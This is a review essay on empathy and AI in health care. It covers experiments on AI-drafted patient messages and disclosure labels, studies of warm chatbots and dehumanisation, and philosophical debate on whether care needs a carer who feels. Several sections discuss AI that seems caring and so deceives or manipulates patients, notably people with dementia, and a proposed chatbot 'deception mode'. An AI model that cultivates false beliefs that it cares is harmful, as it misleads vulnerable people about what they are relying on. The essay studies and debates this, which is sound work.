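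People seem to prefer the statement that describes the doctor as the author. Duke's health system is adopting it, but it would be misleading for messages like those in the experiment, which AI wrote and doctors changed very little. Nobody has tested whether it makes patients feel more cared for, since participants only ranked the statements.

### A doctor's work can improve a message without earning credit

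A doctor's involvement can change the wording of an answer as well as its label. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (Kokita, Haruna and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to 15 questions that dying patients in intensive care or their families might ask. Experienced specialists wrote one set of answers, GPT-5 wrote another, and specialists revised GPT-5's drafts for the third. The 45 raters didn't know which set each answer came from.

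| Median empathy rating, out of 5 | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor revising AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 doctors and nurses | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 15 people outside health care | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

The revised drafts clearly received the highest ratings, and their length did not explain the difference. But different specialists wrote the first and third sets, so the third group may just have included better writers. Kokita and colleagues also had no set in which one doctor revised another doctor's draft, and a second pass might improve any text. There were only 15 raters, all from outside health care and none in the situation described, so the result is weak evidence of how grieving families would respond.

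Readers who didn't know the source thought the joint text was the most empathic of the three, but in the label experiments, readers who knew only that the advice was joint thought it no more empathic than AI's.

One explanation is that the joint label makes people think less of the doctor. The label could mean that a doctor improved the AI's work, or that the doctor did less. Research on other kinds of writing suggests that people often assume the doctor did less. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations that disclosed using AI were trusted less, mainly because using it seemed less legitimate. It also summarises a study in which readers trusted the quality of a text just as much when its writer had used AI, but thought the writer less qualified and less hard-working.

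Effort matters particularly when a message is meant to give support. *PeerPen* (2026) examines an AI writing aid for online mental health communities, where people support others with similar problems. Even participants who found the AI-assisted replies helpful wondered whether the person replying had really engaged with the one asking for help. In such a community, the attention behind a reply is part of the support. Their doubts fit Rubin and colleagues' finding that people valued a "human" reply less the more they suspected AI had helped with it.

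### What people ask for in public discussions

When people discuss health AI as a policy, they usually ask for a human with an AI assistant. *Community perspectives on health AI* (Ryan, Sielaff and colleagues, 2026) reports on five online public deliberations held in Michigan in 2024, in which ordinary people learned about the issue and discussed it before giving their views. The 159 participants received a booklet in advance, then spent five and a half hours listening to experts and talking in small groups.

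Participants wanted AI to assist clinicians, not replace them. They saw it as a source of second opinions and thought patients and clinicians should make the final decisions. Some feared that relying on AI would weaken human relationships. One participant said that when a doctor delivers bad news, "the human empathy should be there". Participants also wanted to know when and how AI was used in their care.

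The participants were unusually well informed, but they were not a representative sample of people in Michigan. Almost half (47%) worked in health care, so they may have had their own reasons for wanting clinicians to stay. Ryan and colleagues also reported themes rather than votes, and drew them from 10 of the 25 small-group discussions. The theme is still plausible, because Friis and Riley's survey found majority support for AI assistance in nearly all occupations.

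A hospital that followed this advice would have doctors use AI as an assistant and tell patients about it. Duke's participants felt slightly less cared for under roughly these conditions.

### Why approval may not carry over to a message

These findings may be consistent, because the two kinds of study offer different alternatives. A patient might prefer a doctor working alone, then a doctor with AI, then AI alone. She would say in a public deliberation that AI should assist doctors and not replace them, and the same ranking would lead her to rate an AI-assisted message below an unassisted one in an experiment.

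This explains only part of the pattern. The same patient should also rate joint advice above AI advice, but participants in the 2024 label experiments by Reis, Reis and Kunde did not. Perhaps they doubted that the doctor had done much. The second study's joint label described a chatbot's answer that a doctor had "revised and supplemented", which could mean that the doctor had thought about it for an hour or only glanced at it.

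People may also consider different benefits when they judge a policy than when they judge a single message. The Michigan participants hoped that AI would shorten waits and leave doctors more time to talk. A patient reading one email can't see the time saved for other patients, but she may wonder how much time her doctor spent on her.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In hospital pilots, many clinicians felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent. They used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all those they did use, so patients who suspect that the doctor barely looked at an AI-assisted reply may often be wrong.

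A doctor's check also addresses some worries better than others. It can catch a dangerous mistake and make someone responsible for the advice, which is much of what the Michigan participants wanted, but it doesn't show that the doctor felt anything while reading. If this fully explained the results, though, the joint label should at least have made the advice seem more reliable, and it didn't.

All of this is inferred from separate groups of people. A researcher could test it by asking the same patients whether they approve of AI-assisted replies, then having them rate how cared for one makes them feel. People who approve and still feel less cared for would show that the two judgments can differ in the same person.

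### Help with a diagnosis and help with comforting words

If empathy is the main thing people miss when AI is involved, a doctor should lose more of her patients' regard by having AI write "I'm so sorry" than by asking it about a scan. She may still choose every word she says to a patient after asking about a scan, but the sympathy was supposed to come from her.

The nearest test is by Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*. They showed 1,276 US adults made-up advertisements for family doctors. Some advertisements mentioned that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, and others didn't mention AI.

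| Doctor's use of AI | Empathy, out of 5 | Willingness to make an appointment, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| Administration | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Diagnosis | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| Treatment | 3.72 | 3.15 |

All three uses of AI made the doctor seem less empathic (d between 0.22 and 0.34), and the effects did not differ reliably. Even AI for paperwork had this effect, although it could leave the doctor more time for patients. Participants also thought these doctors were less competent and less trustworthy, so the lower empathy score probably reflects a worse general impression of the doctor. None of the advertisements mentioned AI helping the doctor comfort anyone.

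AI help with diagnosis doesn't always lower trust, however. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine visits to an eye doctor. In some versions AI only highlighted features in images of the eye, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment, with 570 people, also varied whether the doctor looked at the AI's output straight away or reached her own view first. Participants rated their trust in the decision and their worry that the clinic would overlook their individual circumstances, both out of 7.

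| How the doctor used AI | Trust | Worry about being overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 2.93 |
| Highlighted images, seen straight away | 5.51 | 2.79 |
| Highlighted images, after her own view | 5.54 | 2.89 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen straight away | 4.87 | 3.46 |
| Suggested diagnosis, after her own view | 5.35 | 3.07 |

Trust fell only when the doctor saw the suggested diagnosis straight away. Highlighted images raised trust, though they had made no reliable difference in the first experiment. Participants feared that an early suggestion would sway the doctor. Most were students in their twenties, and nobody rated empathy. The closest thing to empathy here is the worry about being overlooked, described earlier as uniqueness neglect.

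These results may explain why earlier studies of doctors who use AI disagree. Schaffernak and colleagues note that some found no loss of trust. One of these, *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust* (Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues, 2024), surveyed a Dutch hospital's patient panel. Other studies found that trust fell when AI helped. Telling patients that a human is involved may not help much unless they also learn what the human did.

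For a message, the equivalent would be for the doctor to write first. In their review, Howcroft and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which clinicians write the reply and AI then refines its tone and adds empathy. The doctor would clearly have thought about the patient, but AI would supply the empathy, which people value less when they know it came from AI. The reviewers warn that telling patients about the AI might undo the gain, citing a study of online emotional support in which AI-assisted replies seemed more empathic than human ones until users learned about the AI.

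AI could also prompt the doctor without writing for her. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that AI is more likely than doctors to tell a patient with an upset stomach that it is sorry to hear about the nausea. The researchers suggest that such drafts could "nudge" doctors to show more understanding. A doctor who writes her own sentence in response may well mean it, but it is unknown whether patients would see this as different from an AI draft.

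None of these studies directly compares AI help with diagnosis to AI help with comfort. Researchers could test this by sending patients the same message about a worrying scan, but telling one group that the doctor worked alone, another that AI read the scan, and a third that AI drafted the sympathetic sentences. A fourth group could be told that a nurse drafted those sentences. If patients reacted as badly to the nurse's help as to AI's, they would be objecting to a doctor getting help with expressing sympathy, whatever the source.

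## Do machines that seem caring change what people count as human?

The belief that empathy separates humans from machines is about humans as well as AI, so a machine that seems caring could change it in three ways. People might decide that machines can feel or care, put more weight on whatever machines still seem to lack, or think less of human beings.

### Whether people come to believe that AI feels

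A short description of a chatbot can shift beliefs slightly, but many people now talk to chatbots for months. Few studies follow users for even a few weeks and ask whether they think AI feels. The largest, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

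In one experiment, researchers adjusted the internal workings of a language model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned participants to them. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of their own and showed an interest in the user. At the end, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether AI assistants are conscious, have emotions, know that they exist, get upset when insulted and feel pleased when thanked.

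These five ratings averaged 4.9 points higher among people who had talked to a warm version than among those who had talked to a cold one. Most participants still thought AI isn't conscious. The gap was larger, at 11 points, on a separate question about how conscious AI *seems*, so some people evidently found AI more lifelike without concluding that it has a mind.

Kirk and colleagues asked about these beliefs only at the end, so the warm versions may have raised them or the cold ones lowered them. In a second experiment, 1,506 people talked to the chatbot just once, and a month later its warmth made no reliable difference to their beliefs. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated conversations before they change their minds about AI in general, but a single conversation may have had an effect that wore off within the month. The questions also leave out motivational empathy.

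The weekly ratings come closer to measuring empathy. Participants said how connected they felt to the chatbot, whether it was aware of what they were thinking or feeling, and whether it really understood them. The combined score was 10 points higher for the warm versions, but it fell by 1.7 points a week overall, and faster for warmer chatbots. In the longitudinal study mentioned earlier, by contrast, perceived empathy rose among people who kept using chatbots for emotional purposes.

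After the four weeks, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Most participants thought AI isn't conscious, so many of those who said goodbye probably didn't expect the chatbot to care whether they did.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Once a week, participants rated the agency, experience, consciousness and human likeness of the chatbot or game. People who had most wanted company and support at the start saw more of a mind in Replika (a correlation of 0.40), while loneliness was almost uncorrelated with seeing a mind in it (0.03). However, only 78 people completed the chatbot condition, and the wish for company wasn't randomised. Players also attributed some mind to the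 word games, so these ratings don't always reflect a considered belief.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) suggests that such impressions can change from week to week. Over four weeks, people who already had an AI companion rated how humanlike a new chatbot seemed, and the researchers compared these ratings with those for the companion. The gap was 0.13 in the first week, 0.67 in the second and 0.27 in the fourth, but only the second-week gap was statistically reliable.

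None of this research shows whether the same people become more convinced over the weeks that AI feels or cares. Kirk's experiment gives the best evidence that a month with a warm chatbot has an effect, but the difference it found was small.

### Valuing what machines lack

People could also keep the line between humans and machines but change what they think is important about being human. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested this in five studies with 5,111 people, published in 2023. They began with a list of 20 human attributes (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). They expected people to see ten as shared with AI, such as using logic, remembering things and communicating, and the other ten as distinctive to humans, such as feeling love, having relationships, being moral and having a sense of humour.

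A survey of 200 people largely confirmed this division. Respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, but the gap was small for the shared ones and large for the distinctive ones.

In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the "artificial intelligence revolution" or what makes trees remarkable, then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. Santoro and Monin call this the AI effect. They had also expected these readers to rate the shared attributes as less essential, but that didn't happen.

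Further experiments tested other explanations, such as participants guessing what the researchers wanted. In one, a brief statement that AI was improving was enough to produce the effect.

"Essential to being human" is close to what Haslam calls human nature, which separates people from machines more than from animals. The AI effect suggests that this sense of "human" becomes more prominent when people think about machines. Monin makes a similar point about history. When people compared themselves with animals, they took pride in reason and language, abilities that phones now have too.

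The list included love and relationships, which are close to empathy, but not empathy itself. Participants read about AI's progress in general, not about a machine that seemed to care for anyone. If they came to think that AI can love, they might stop treating love as distinctively human. They might still consider it essential to being human, since the attributes people already shared with AI lost no importance.

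The AI effect might make people keener to have humans in caring roles, but these experiments didn't test that. Monin predicts that employers will increasingly want interpersonal skills, and agrees that teachers and caregivers might gain respect and pay.

The effect may also be different today. In an article for SPSP, a society for personality and social psychologists, Santoro and Monin note that they collected their data before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They wonder whether people will get used to AI's progress and stop redefining themselves in response. There seem to be no direct replications, and in a new study the control group, who read about trees, would probably have AI on their minds anyway.

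### Thinking less of people

Kim and McGill (2024) found a less flattering effect in *AI-induced dehumanization*. In the first of their five experiments, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a humanoid robot, either dancing to music or doing parkour. Everyone then read the same description of Atlas as a search and rescue robot.

People who had seen the robot dance thought it had more of a mind than those who had not (3.29 against 2.81 out of 7, d = 0.51). They were also more willing to support replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms and tracking their movements with wristbands (3.04 against 2.64, d = 0.38). Support was low in both groups, but seeing the robot dance seems to have made people slightly less considerate of workers.

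In an experiment in the appendix to *AI-induced dehumanization*, 202 participants read about a smart mirror for home workouts. Some read that it sent encouraging personal messages, and others that it measured posture and bodily signals accurately. Those who read about the encouraging mirror saw it as having more of a mind (d = 0.91) and were more willing to support the same treatment of workers (d = 0.40).

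Kim and McGill explain this as assimilation, in which people's judgment of one thing shifts toward their judgment of something similar. For example, people trust politicians in general less after thinking about one involved in a scandal. A machine that seems to have emotions seems more like a person, so people start to judge it and humans together. Because they still think the machine has much less of a mind than a human, this lowers their view of humans.

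The other four main experiments measured how human people seemed. The results for the second are for a robot with ordinary abilities.

| Experiment | Machine that seemed more emotional | Comparison | How participants judged people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (451 people) | Dancing robot | The same robot doing parkour | More dehumanised: 3.32 against 2.99 out of 7 (d = 0.32) |
| 3 (651 people) | AI therapy program | AI diagnosis program | More dehumanised: 3.12 against 2.92 out of 7 (d = 0.17) |
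| 4 (280 people) | AI that responds to emotions with empathy | AI with limited emotional abilities | A typical person seemed less human: 78 against 83 out of 100 (d = 0.27) |
| 5 (331 people) | Customer service assistant that adapts to feelings | Assistant that summarises customers' details | A human operator seemed less human: 84 against 88 out of 100 (d = 0.23) |

The therapy program is the closest to a caring role. Participants who read about it were more likely to see people as cold, mechanical or superficial, but not reliably more likely to see them as unsophisticated or lacking self-restraint. In Haslam's terms, they saw people as having less human nature, but how far they saw people as having uniquely human traits hardly changed. This experiment also included a neutral program that analysed surveys, and the therapy program lowered participants' view of humans compared with the survey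 program too (d = 0.21).

The second experiment also supports the idea of assimilation. When the robot also had X-ray and infrared vision, the result reversed, and people who saw it dance dehumanised others less than those who saw it do parkour (d = 0.37). A robot with these powers is hard to put in the same category as humans, so people may have contrasted humans with it instead.

The fourth experiment is harder to interpret because its article about AI's limits praised humans as well as criticising machines. It said that robots "lack the intrinsic human empathy and intuition" needed to connect with people. This may have raised readers' opinion of people, in which case the other article may not have lowered it.

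Two experiments also measured real choices. In the fourth, participants read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose a gift card they might win. Of those who had read about emotionally capable AI, 65% chose Amazon over Costco, compared with 52% of the others. In the fifth, 37% of those who read about the emotionally sensitive assistant donated a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for customer service staff, compared with 50% of the others.

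These differences are fairly large, but the paper estimates that assimilation accounts for only about a tenth or less of either effect. This is the share explained by participants seeing AI as more humanlike, therefore seeing people as less humanlike, and choosing accordingly. Readers impressed by AI may simply have felt better about a technology company. People who read about the sensitive assistant may have expected staff to face fewer angry callers and need less help.

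Santoro and Monin's results seem to point the other way, but they concern which traits people consider essential to being human, not how strongly people see those traits in others. Someone can think that love is essential to being human and still find most people cold. The machines also differed. An article about AI's general progress leaves the emotional difference between humans and machines mostly intact, while a therapy program that responds to subtle emotions makes it less clear. Caring chatbots may therefore be more likely than clever ones to lower people's view of each other. Nobody seems to have tested both effects in the same people.

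Kim and McGill's participants also only watched or read about machines, and answered questions straight afterwards. Guingrich and Graziano's three-week study found little sign of harm from actual use. Replika made no overall difference to people's social health, and those who thought it had more of a mind reported better effects on their relationships with family and friends. They may have liked Replika and so spoken well of everything about it, but the result is the opposite of what assimilation would suggest.

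### What people think of those who turn to AI

A low opinion of machines may also extend to the people who use them. Dang and Liu (2024), in *Extended artificial intelligence aversion*, found that people see those who seek advice from AI as less human than those who ask a human expert. The paper's supplement reports three more experiments. In each, participants read about someone called Zhang, who got help from either AI or a human, and rated Zhang's traits out of 7. The effect sizes are calculated from the averages and spreads in the supplement.

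| What Zhang needed | Human nature, AI against human help | Uniquely human traits, AI against human help |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on a wedding gift | 5.26 against 6.05 (d = 0.98) | 5.52 against 6.01 (d = 0.59) |
| Reading for an essay | 5.22 against 5.76 (d = 0.69) | 5.42 against 5.73 (d = 0.34) |
| A medical diagnosis | 5.41 against 5.70 (d = 0.49) | 5.71 against 5.74 (no reliable difference) |

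In all three experiments, Zhang's ratings fell more on human nature, which includes warmth and emotion. Dang and Liu attribute the loss to people feeling less similar to someone who consults AI. In the wedding experiment, this drop in perceived similarity was about four times as large among people who disliked AI as among those who liked it.

The human nature score is a doubtful measure of emotional capacity, however, because it may mostly reflect how nice Zhang seemed. It went up when participants saw him as friendly, sociable and trusting, and down when they saw him as impatient, impulsive or jealous. Machines are never jealous, so someone who thought Zhang was machine-like could have rated him as less jealous, which would have raised his score. In another of Dang and Liu's studies, participants wrote about a manager assessing job applicants. They used fewer words about competence when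 he used an algorithm than when he consulted a specialist, but about as many about warmth.

The comparison with an expert may also exaggerate the effect. Consulting a specialist in wedding customs takes more effort than asking ChatGPT, so participants may have been judging how much trouble the man took for his friend. They also thought AI was a less appropriate way to choose a gift. This explained part of the difference, but perceived similarity still mattered after the researchers accounted for it.

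Being seen as less human matters to patients mainly if it leads others to treat them worse. In the medical experiment, participants were just as willing to reimburse Zhang's costs and offer him follow-up care when AI had diagnosed him (5.31 against 5.24). According to the supplement, seeing him as less human still indirectly reduced their willingness to help. If so, something else about his using AI offset that reduction. Participants were, however, less willing to help the student with later work when he had used ChatGPT for his essay (d = 0.32).

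A woman who tells her sister that she talks to a chatbot about her divorce might seem colder than someone who sees a counsellor, or she might just seem lonelier and more in need of a visit. If she expects to seem cold, she may keep the chatbot secret and miss the chance of a visit. Researchers could test how others would react by describing the same woman as talking to a chatbot, a counsellor or nobody, then asking people how warm she seems and whether they would call her. The comparison with talking to nobody matters most, because that is the realistic alternative for many people who use chatbots for support.

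## Does good care require a carer who feels?

Surveys can show how many people want a carer who feels for them, but not whether they are right to want one. They might want comfort, honesty, someone who will take responsibility for mistakes, or the attention of another human being. A carer may be able to provide some of these without feeling anything.

### Empathy that costs something

Anat Perry made one of the best-known cases for human empathy in a 2023 article in Nature Human Behaviour, which Tagesson and Stenseke quote in their reply. Perry argues that people who know AI wrote a message can't sense that anyone shares their pain or joy, and that human empathy is valuable because it is demanding and finite, while "AI entails no emotional or time cost".

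Perry's research group set out the argument about cost more fully in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024). Its premises are roughly these:

1. Empathy takes time and emotional energy, and people have a limited amount of both.
2. They therefore choose whom to spend it on, and usually favour people close to them.
3. When someone spends it on you, this shows that you matter to them.
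4. A reply costs a chatbot nothing, and it would answer anyone else just as eagerly.

If all four are true, a chatbot's sympathy can't show that you matter to it, however good the wording is.

This argument fits friends better than professionals. A nurse doesn't choose her patients, and the hospital pays her to look after them, although she does decide who gets her spare ten minutes. The argument also doesn't strictly require feeling, because someone can give up an evening for you out of duty.

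Perry has since suggested why it might matter that empathy demands something of the person who gives it. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026), a conference abstract, argues that people value empathy partly because it predicts how someone will treat them in future. A friend who sits up with you tonight will probably help next month as well. If prediction were all that mattered, though, a reliable chatbot could offer some of the same assurance. Perry seems undecided about where the value comes from. The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026) reports a talk in which Perry wondered whether it comes from physically feeling another person's pain, from people's limited capacity to care, or from the fact that empathy can be mutual.

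### Whether changing attitudes would settle it

Tagesson and Stenseke object that the value of empathy can't depend only on what the recipient thinks of it. A parent's empathy is good for a child even if the child doesn't believe in it. Even if the value did depend on attitudes, those attitudes can change. For example, people rated a chatbot as more empathetic after reading that it cared about them. So Tagesson and Stenseke argue that people's present dislike of AI empathy doesn't show that such empathy is worthless.

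This is a good reply to anyone who argues only from people's reactions, but those reactions may rest on a true belief. Suppose a woman treasures a birthday card from her manager, then learns that software sends one to every employee. She could learn not to mind, but she would still be right that her manager hadn't thought of her. People might also come to accept AI empathy while something was still missing from it. The example of the parent doesn't do much to support AI empathy, because the parent really does care about the child.

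Tagesson and Stenseke also question whether empathy has to be scarce. They cite an experiment in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug someone from another social group. They doubt that the person hugged would think the hug less genuine after hearing about the lesson. That seems right, but the person giving the hug still spent time on it, and their time is limited whatever they believe about empathy.

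Their most interesting suggestion is a personalised AI that puts one person above everyone else. This would address the complaint that a chatbot treats all users alike, though the AI would still give up nothing by attending to that person. Perry might add that the AI never chose its user. But parents mostly don't choose their particular children, and people don't think less of their love for that reason, so choice may matter less than the argument implies.

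### An obstacle that better engineering could not remove

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, make a stronger claim. They argue that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both", and that no improvement in design or computing power would change this. On their account, clinical empathy means imagining how a situation feels to one particular patient, guided by emotional resonance with her. They give three reasons why medicine needs it:

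- Patients tell more to doctors who seem attuned to them. A patient might say anxiously that her headache "just kept coming back", and explain why only if the doctor picks up on her worry.
- Patients don't follow about half of medical recommendations. They follow more of them when they trust the doctor, and they trust the doctor more when they sense genuine worry about them.
- People with cancer cope better with the diagnosis, and look for support more actively, if they feel that their doctor empathised when discussing it.

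AI can't resonate with a patient, the argument continues, so it can't provide empathic care.

All three benefits depend on what the patient perceives. The research concerned human clinicians, so it can't show what would happen if a patient perceived the same attunement in a machine. Some evidence suggests the benefits might partly carry over. Rubin and colleagues mention a study of online therapy with a human guide, in which patients' relationship with the program predicted how much their symptoms improved, while their relationship with the therapist predicted whether they continued treatment. These are only correlations, but they support Montemayor and colleagues' view more for continuing treatment than for improving symptoms.

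To rule out AI that successfully seems empathic, Montemayor and colleagues need to show that it is wrong to give patients this impression. They argue that it is manipulative because it triggers a social response in the patient when no one in the interaction is attuned to her. Their medical argument therefore relies on the claim that the AI deceives patients.

They also say that "the provider of empathy needs no qualitative states", meaning that a carer can empathise without having any subjective experience. The carer does need to follow the patient's emotional shifts attentively and to want to help. This is closer to motivational than to emotional empathy.

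Some argue that AI can only "care" for a patient by accident, because it has no intention to help anyone. It is plausible that AI lacks this intention, but it doesn't follow that any help it gives is accidental. A smoke alarm has no intentions either, and it goes off in a fire because it was designed to.

Montemayor and colleagues accept some uses of AI. A competent patient who knows she is talking to AI could use it as a "smart journal" that gives feedback on her emotions. They object to calling this empathy, because health systems short of money could use the word to justify cutting the hours staff spend with patients.

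### Comfort that rests on a mistake

The best-known version of the deception objection is about robots for older people. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, argue roughly as follows:

1. People feel cared for by a robot because they believe, perhaps unconsciously, that it cares about them.
2. That belief is false.
3. Most people want to be cared for, and not just to believe that they are.
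4. A robot that makes them happy in this way therefore doesn't give them what they want.
5. Anyone who uses it for this purpose intends to deceive them, and treats them as objects to manipulate, even if the aim is to make them happy.

To support the third premise, they use a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick. They say most people would refuse to exchange their real lives for a machine's convincing illusion of a better one.

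The first premise now looks doubtful for many adults. Most of the chatbot users whom Cao and colleagues interviewed denied that chatbots care but still valued their support. Sparrow and Sparrow had expected that someone who wasn't fooled would get little from a robot, like the enjoyment of an interesting view from a window. The objection is much stronger for someone with dementia, who may be unable to remember that the kind voice belongs to a machine.

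The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh questions whether deception is always wrong. *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2015) separates three complaints: that the robot intends to deceive, that its emotions aren't real, and that it pretends to be something it is not. Present robots have no intentions, though their designers may intend an illusion. But nobody objects when film-makers show small children talking bears and rabbits. The comparison is limited because parents don't usually rely on films to care for their children.

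Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) point out that a robot can mislead people in harmful ways even if nobody means it to. If it seems sentient, people may trust it too much or leave vulnerable people in its care.

Coeckelbergh argues in *Care robots and the future of ICT-mediated elderly care* that carers must consider what a person can understand, so good care may sometimes involve deception. Coeckelbergh worries less about deception than about technology leaving people less engaged with the things and people around them. By that standard, a robot pet could be good for a care home if residents gathered round it and talked to each other, but bad if each sat alone with one.

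Consent could remove some of the problem. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 articles on chatbots as therapists. One proposal in those articles would let users choose a "deception mode" in which the chatbot acts more like a human. Someone with early dementia could perhaps choose this in advance, although she might later become distressed in ways she hadn't foreseen.

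Sparrow and Sparrow propose a different test, asking older people themselves. Participants would hear from both robotics researchers and critics, and would compare robots with real alternatives, such as human care for fewer hours. Sparrow and Sparrow think it highly unlikely that older people would approve of most of the proposed robots.

### Judging care by what the patient receives

In *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) ask whether AI's words help people feel understood and cared for, setting aside whether AI really empathises. If so, they argue, AI could improve many lives. People can become absorbed in a television character they know is fictional, and they may benefit from a chatbot's sympathy in the same way.

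Inzlicht and colleagues also point out that human empathy is unreliable. People tire of empathising, avoid it with strangers and favour their own group. ChatGPT did none of these things when they tried prompts based on classic experiments. This was an informal test of an early version, so it is weak evidence that AI treats everyone fairly. Several of the articles in Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues' review warn that chatbots may misunderstand or stigmatise people from groups poorly represented in their training data.

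AI would respond to anyone in the same way, which Perry considers a weakness and Inzlicht and colleagues consider a strength. Both could be right about different relationships, since people want their friends to favour them but a nurse should not favour one patient over another.

Even for Inzlicht and colleagues, feeling heard can't be all that matters. They call it dishonest to use empathic AI without telling people, and they worry that a chatbot with unlimited sympathy will validate someone's wish to exploit a partner. If care were judged only by how the user felt, the partner's interests wouldn't count.

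Another argument on the same side is that the clinical definition of empathy doesn't require doctors to share a patient's grief, so requiring AI to share it would hold AI to a stricter standard than doctors.

The definition is less favourable to AI than it sounds. Howcroft and colleagues cite an analysis that breaks it into six parts:

- discovering what the patient is going through
- understanding it
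- checking that understanding with her
- showing some emotional response, such as concern
- acting to help
- maintaining boundaries

An AI can show concern without having any, but such definitions were mostly written with human clinicians in mind, probably on the assumption that the concern would be real. Other feelings may have been left out because nobody doubted that clinicians had them. Definitions also differ within health care, and Montemayor and colleagues include emotional resonance in theirs.

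Even so, critics who don't expect doctors to share every patient's grief can't reject AI merely because it doesn't share that grief, so they have to explain what else it lacks.

### A nurse who says the right words

Suppose a nurse near the end of a night shift sits down with a man who has just learned that his cancer has spread. She says, "That must be frightening. I'll stay until your daughter gets here." She speaks gently and does stay, but she feels only a wish to go home. In the next room, a chatbot on a tablet says the same thing to another man with the same news, and talks to him until his daughter arrives.

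Cases like the nurse's are probably common. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues note that therapists, too, may sometimes perform empathy because they are burnt out or distracted. Calling the nurse's care bad would be harsh, so good care doesn't seem to require feeling at every moment.

Comfort is the easiest part of care for the chatbot to match. Both men may feel less alone, and the nurse's patient gets the benefits that Montemayor and colleagues describe as long as he thinks she is attuned to him. Her numbness could make her miss something, such as a hint that he is in pain. The chatbot doesn't get tired, but it can't detect that the man using it has cold hands unless it has been equipped to do so.

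The case also separates Perry's two arguments. Neither the nurse nor the chatbot shares the man's fear, so she does no better in that respect. But she has very little energy left and uses some of it on him. If empathy matters because of the effort it takes, her kind words may be worth more than the same words from a well-rested colleague.

Neither the nurse nor the chatbot makes a false claim about feelings, as either would have by saying "My heart aches for you." The difference is in what the men are likely to assume. The nurse's patient probably thinks she cares about him, and in a lasting sense she may, since she might well be upset for him after a night's sleep. The other man is wrong if he thinks the chatbot cares, but nobody has deceived him if he knows what it is and likes the company anyway.

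Responsibility has little to do with feeling. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong painkiller, she has to explain herself, and the hospital can discipline her whether or not she felt anything. A chatbot can't be held responsible for a mistake, and the articles in Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues' review disagree about whether its designers, the clinicians or the organisation should be. A hospital could solve much of this problem by making a named clinician responsible. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that patients must be able to identify a responsible professional whenever advice requires clinical judgment.

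Recognition is harder to replace. *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues that patients can reasonably expect mutual recognition from a clinician. The idea comes from the philosopher Hegel and means roughly that each person treats the other as someone whose point of view counts. The article describes recognition as more fundamental than empathy because honesty and respect for a patient's choices depend on it.

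In Sparrow and Sparrow's example, a care home resident who tells a cleaner how she wants her furniture arranged has some control over her life, partly because another human being takes her wishes seriously. A robot could move the furniture, but it wouldn't take her wishes seriously.

A nurse who feels numb can still recognise her patient as a person. She knows that she could be in his bed one day, and she has decided that his fear is reason enough to stay. He can recognise her too, for example by telling her that she looks exhausted and should sit down. A patient whose carer is an AI on a tablet has nobody to be kind to in this way.

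Suppose the nurse has never felt anything for any patient, but does everything a good nurse would do because she wants to keep her job. Her patient might be hurt to find this out, because he had assumed that she would care on a better day. If he would still rather have her than the chatbot, he wants a human carer, but not necessarily one who feels for him.

A patient who talks to a chatbot loses little comfort and is deceived only if he misunderstands what he is talking to. His clearest loss is recognition by another person.

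How much a carer's feelings matter depends on the task. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) says that an AI care assistant mainly has to help, but that many think patients in therapy or treatment for long-term illness need to feel truly cared for. Rubin and colleagues add that people call crisis helplines mainly to have someone to talk to.

The nurse's exhaustion also has causes. Coeckelbergh argues that modern health care often makes it hard for carers to form meaningful relationships with patients. Replacing her with a chatbot would avoid her bad nights, but the hospital could also hire another nurse.

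### If an AI did feel

Some of these arguments are only about present AI. Rubin and colleagues, for example, say that AI lacks emotional and motivational empathy "at least in its current form". *Why care resists coding* also discusses medical AI as developers currently design it, but attributes its limits to how they build it and not simply to unfinished technology.

Sparrow and Sparrow think it highly unlikely that robots will ever have real emotions. They argue that the right response to suffering is sometimes to be moved to tears because we share the sufferer's frailties, which a robot does not. But they accept that if robots did become capable of love and friendship, there would presumably be nothing wrong with replacing human relationships with robot ones.

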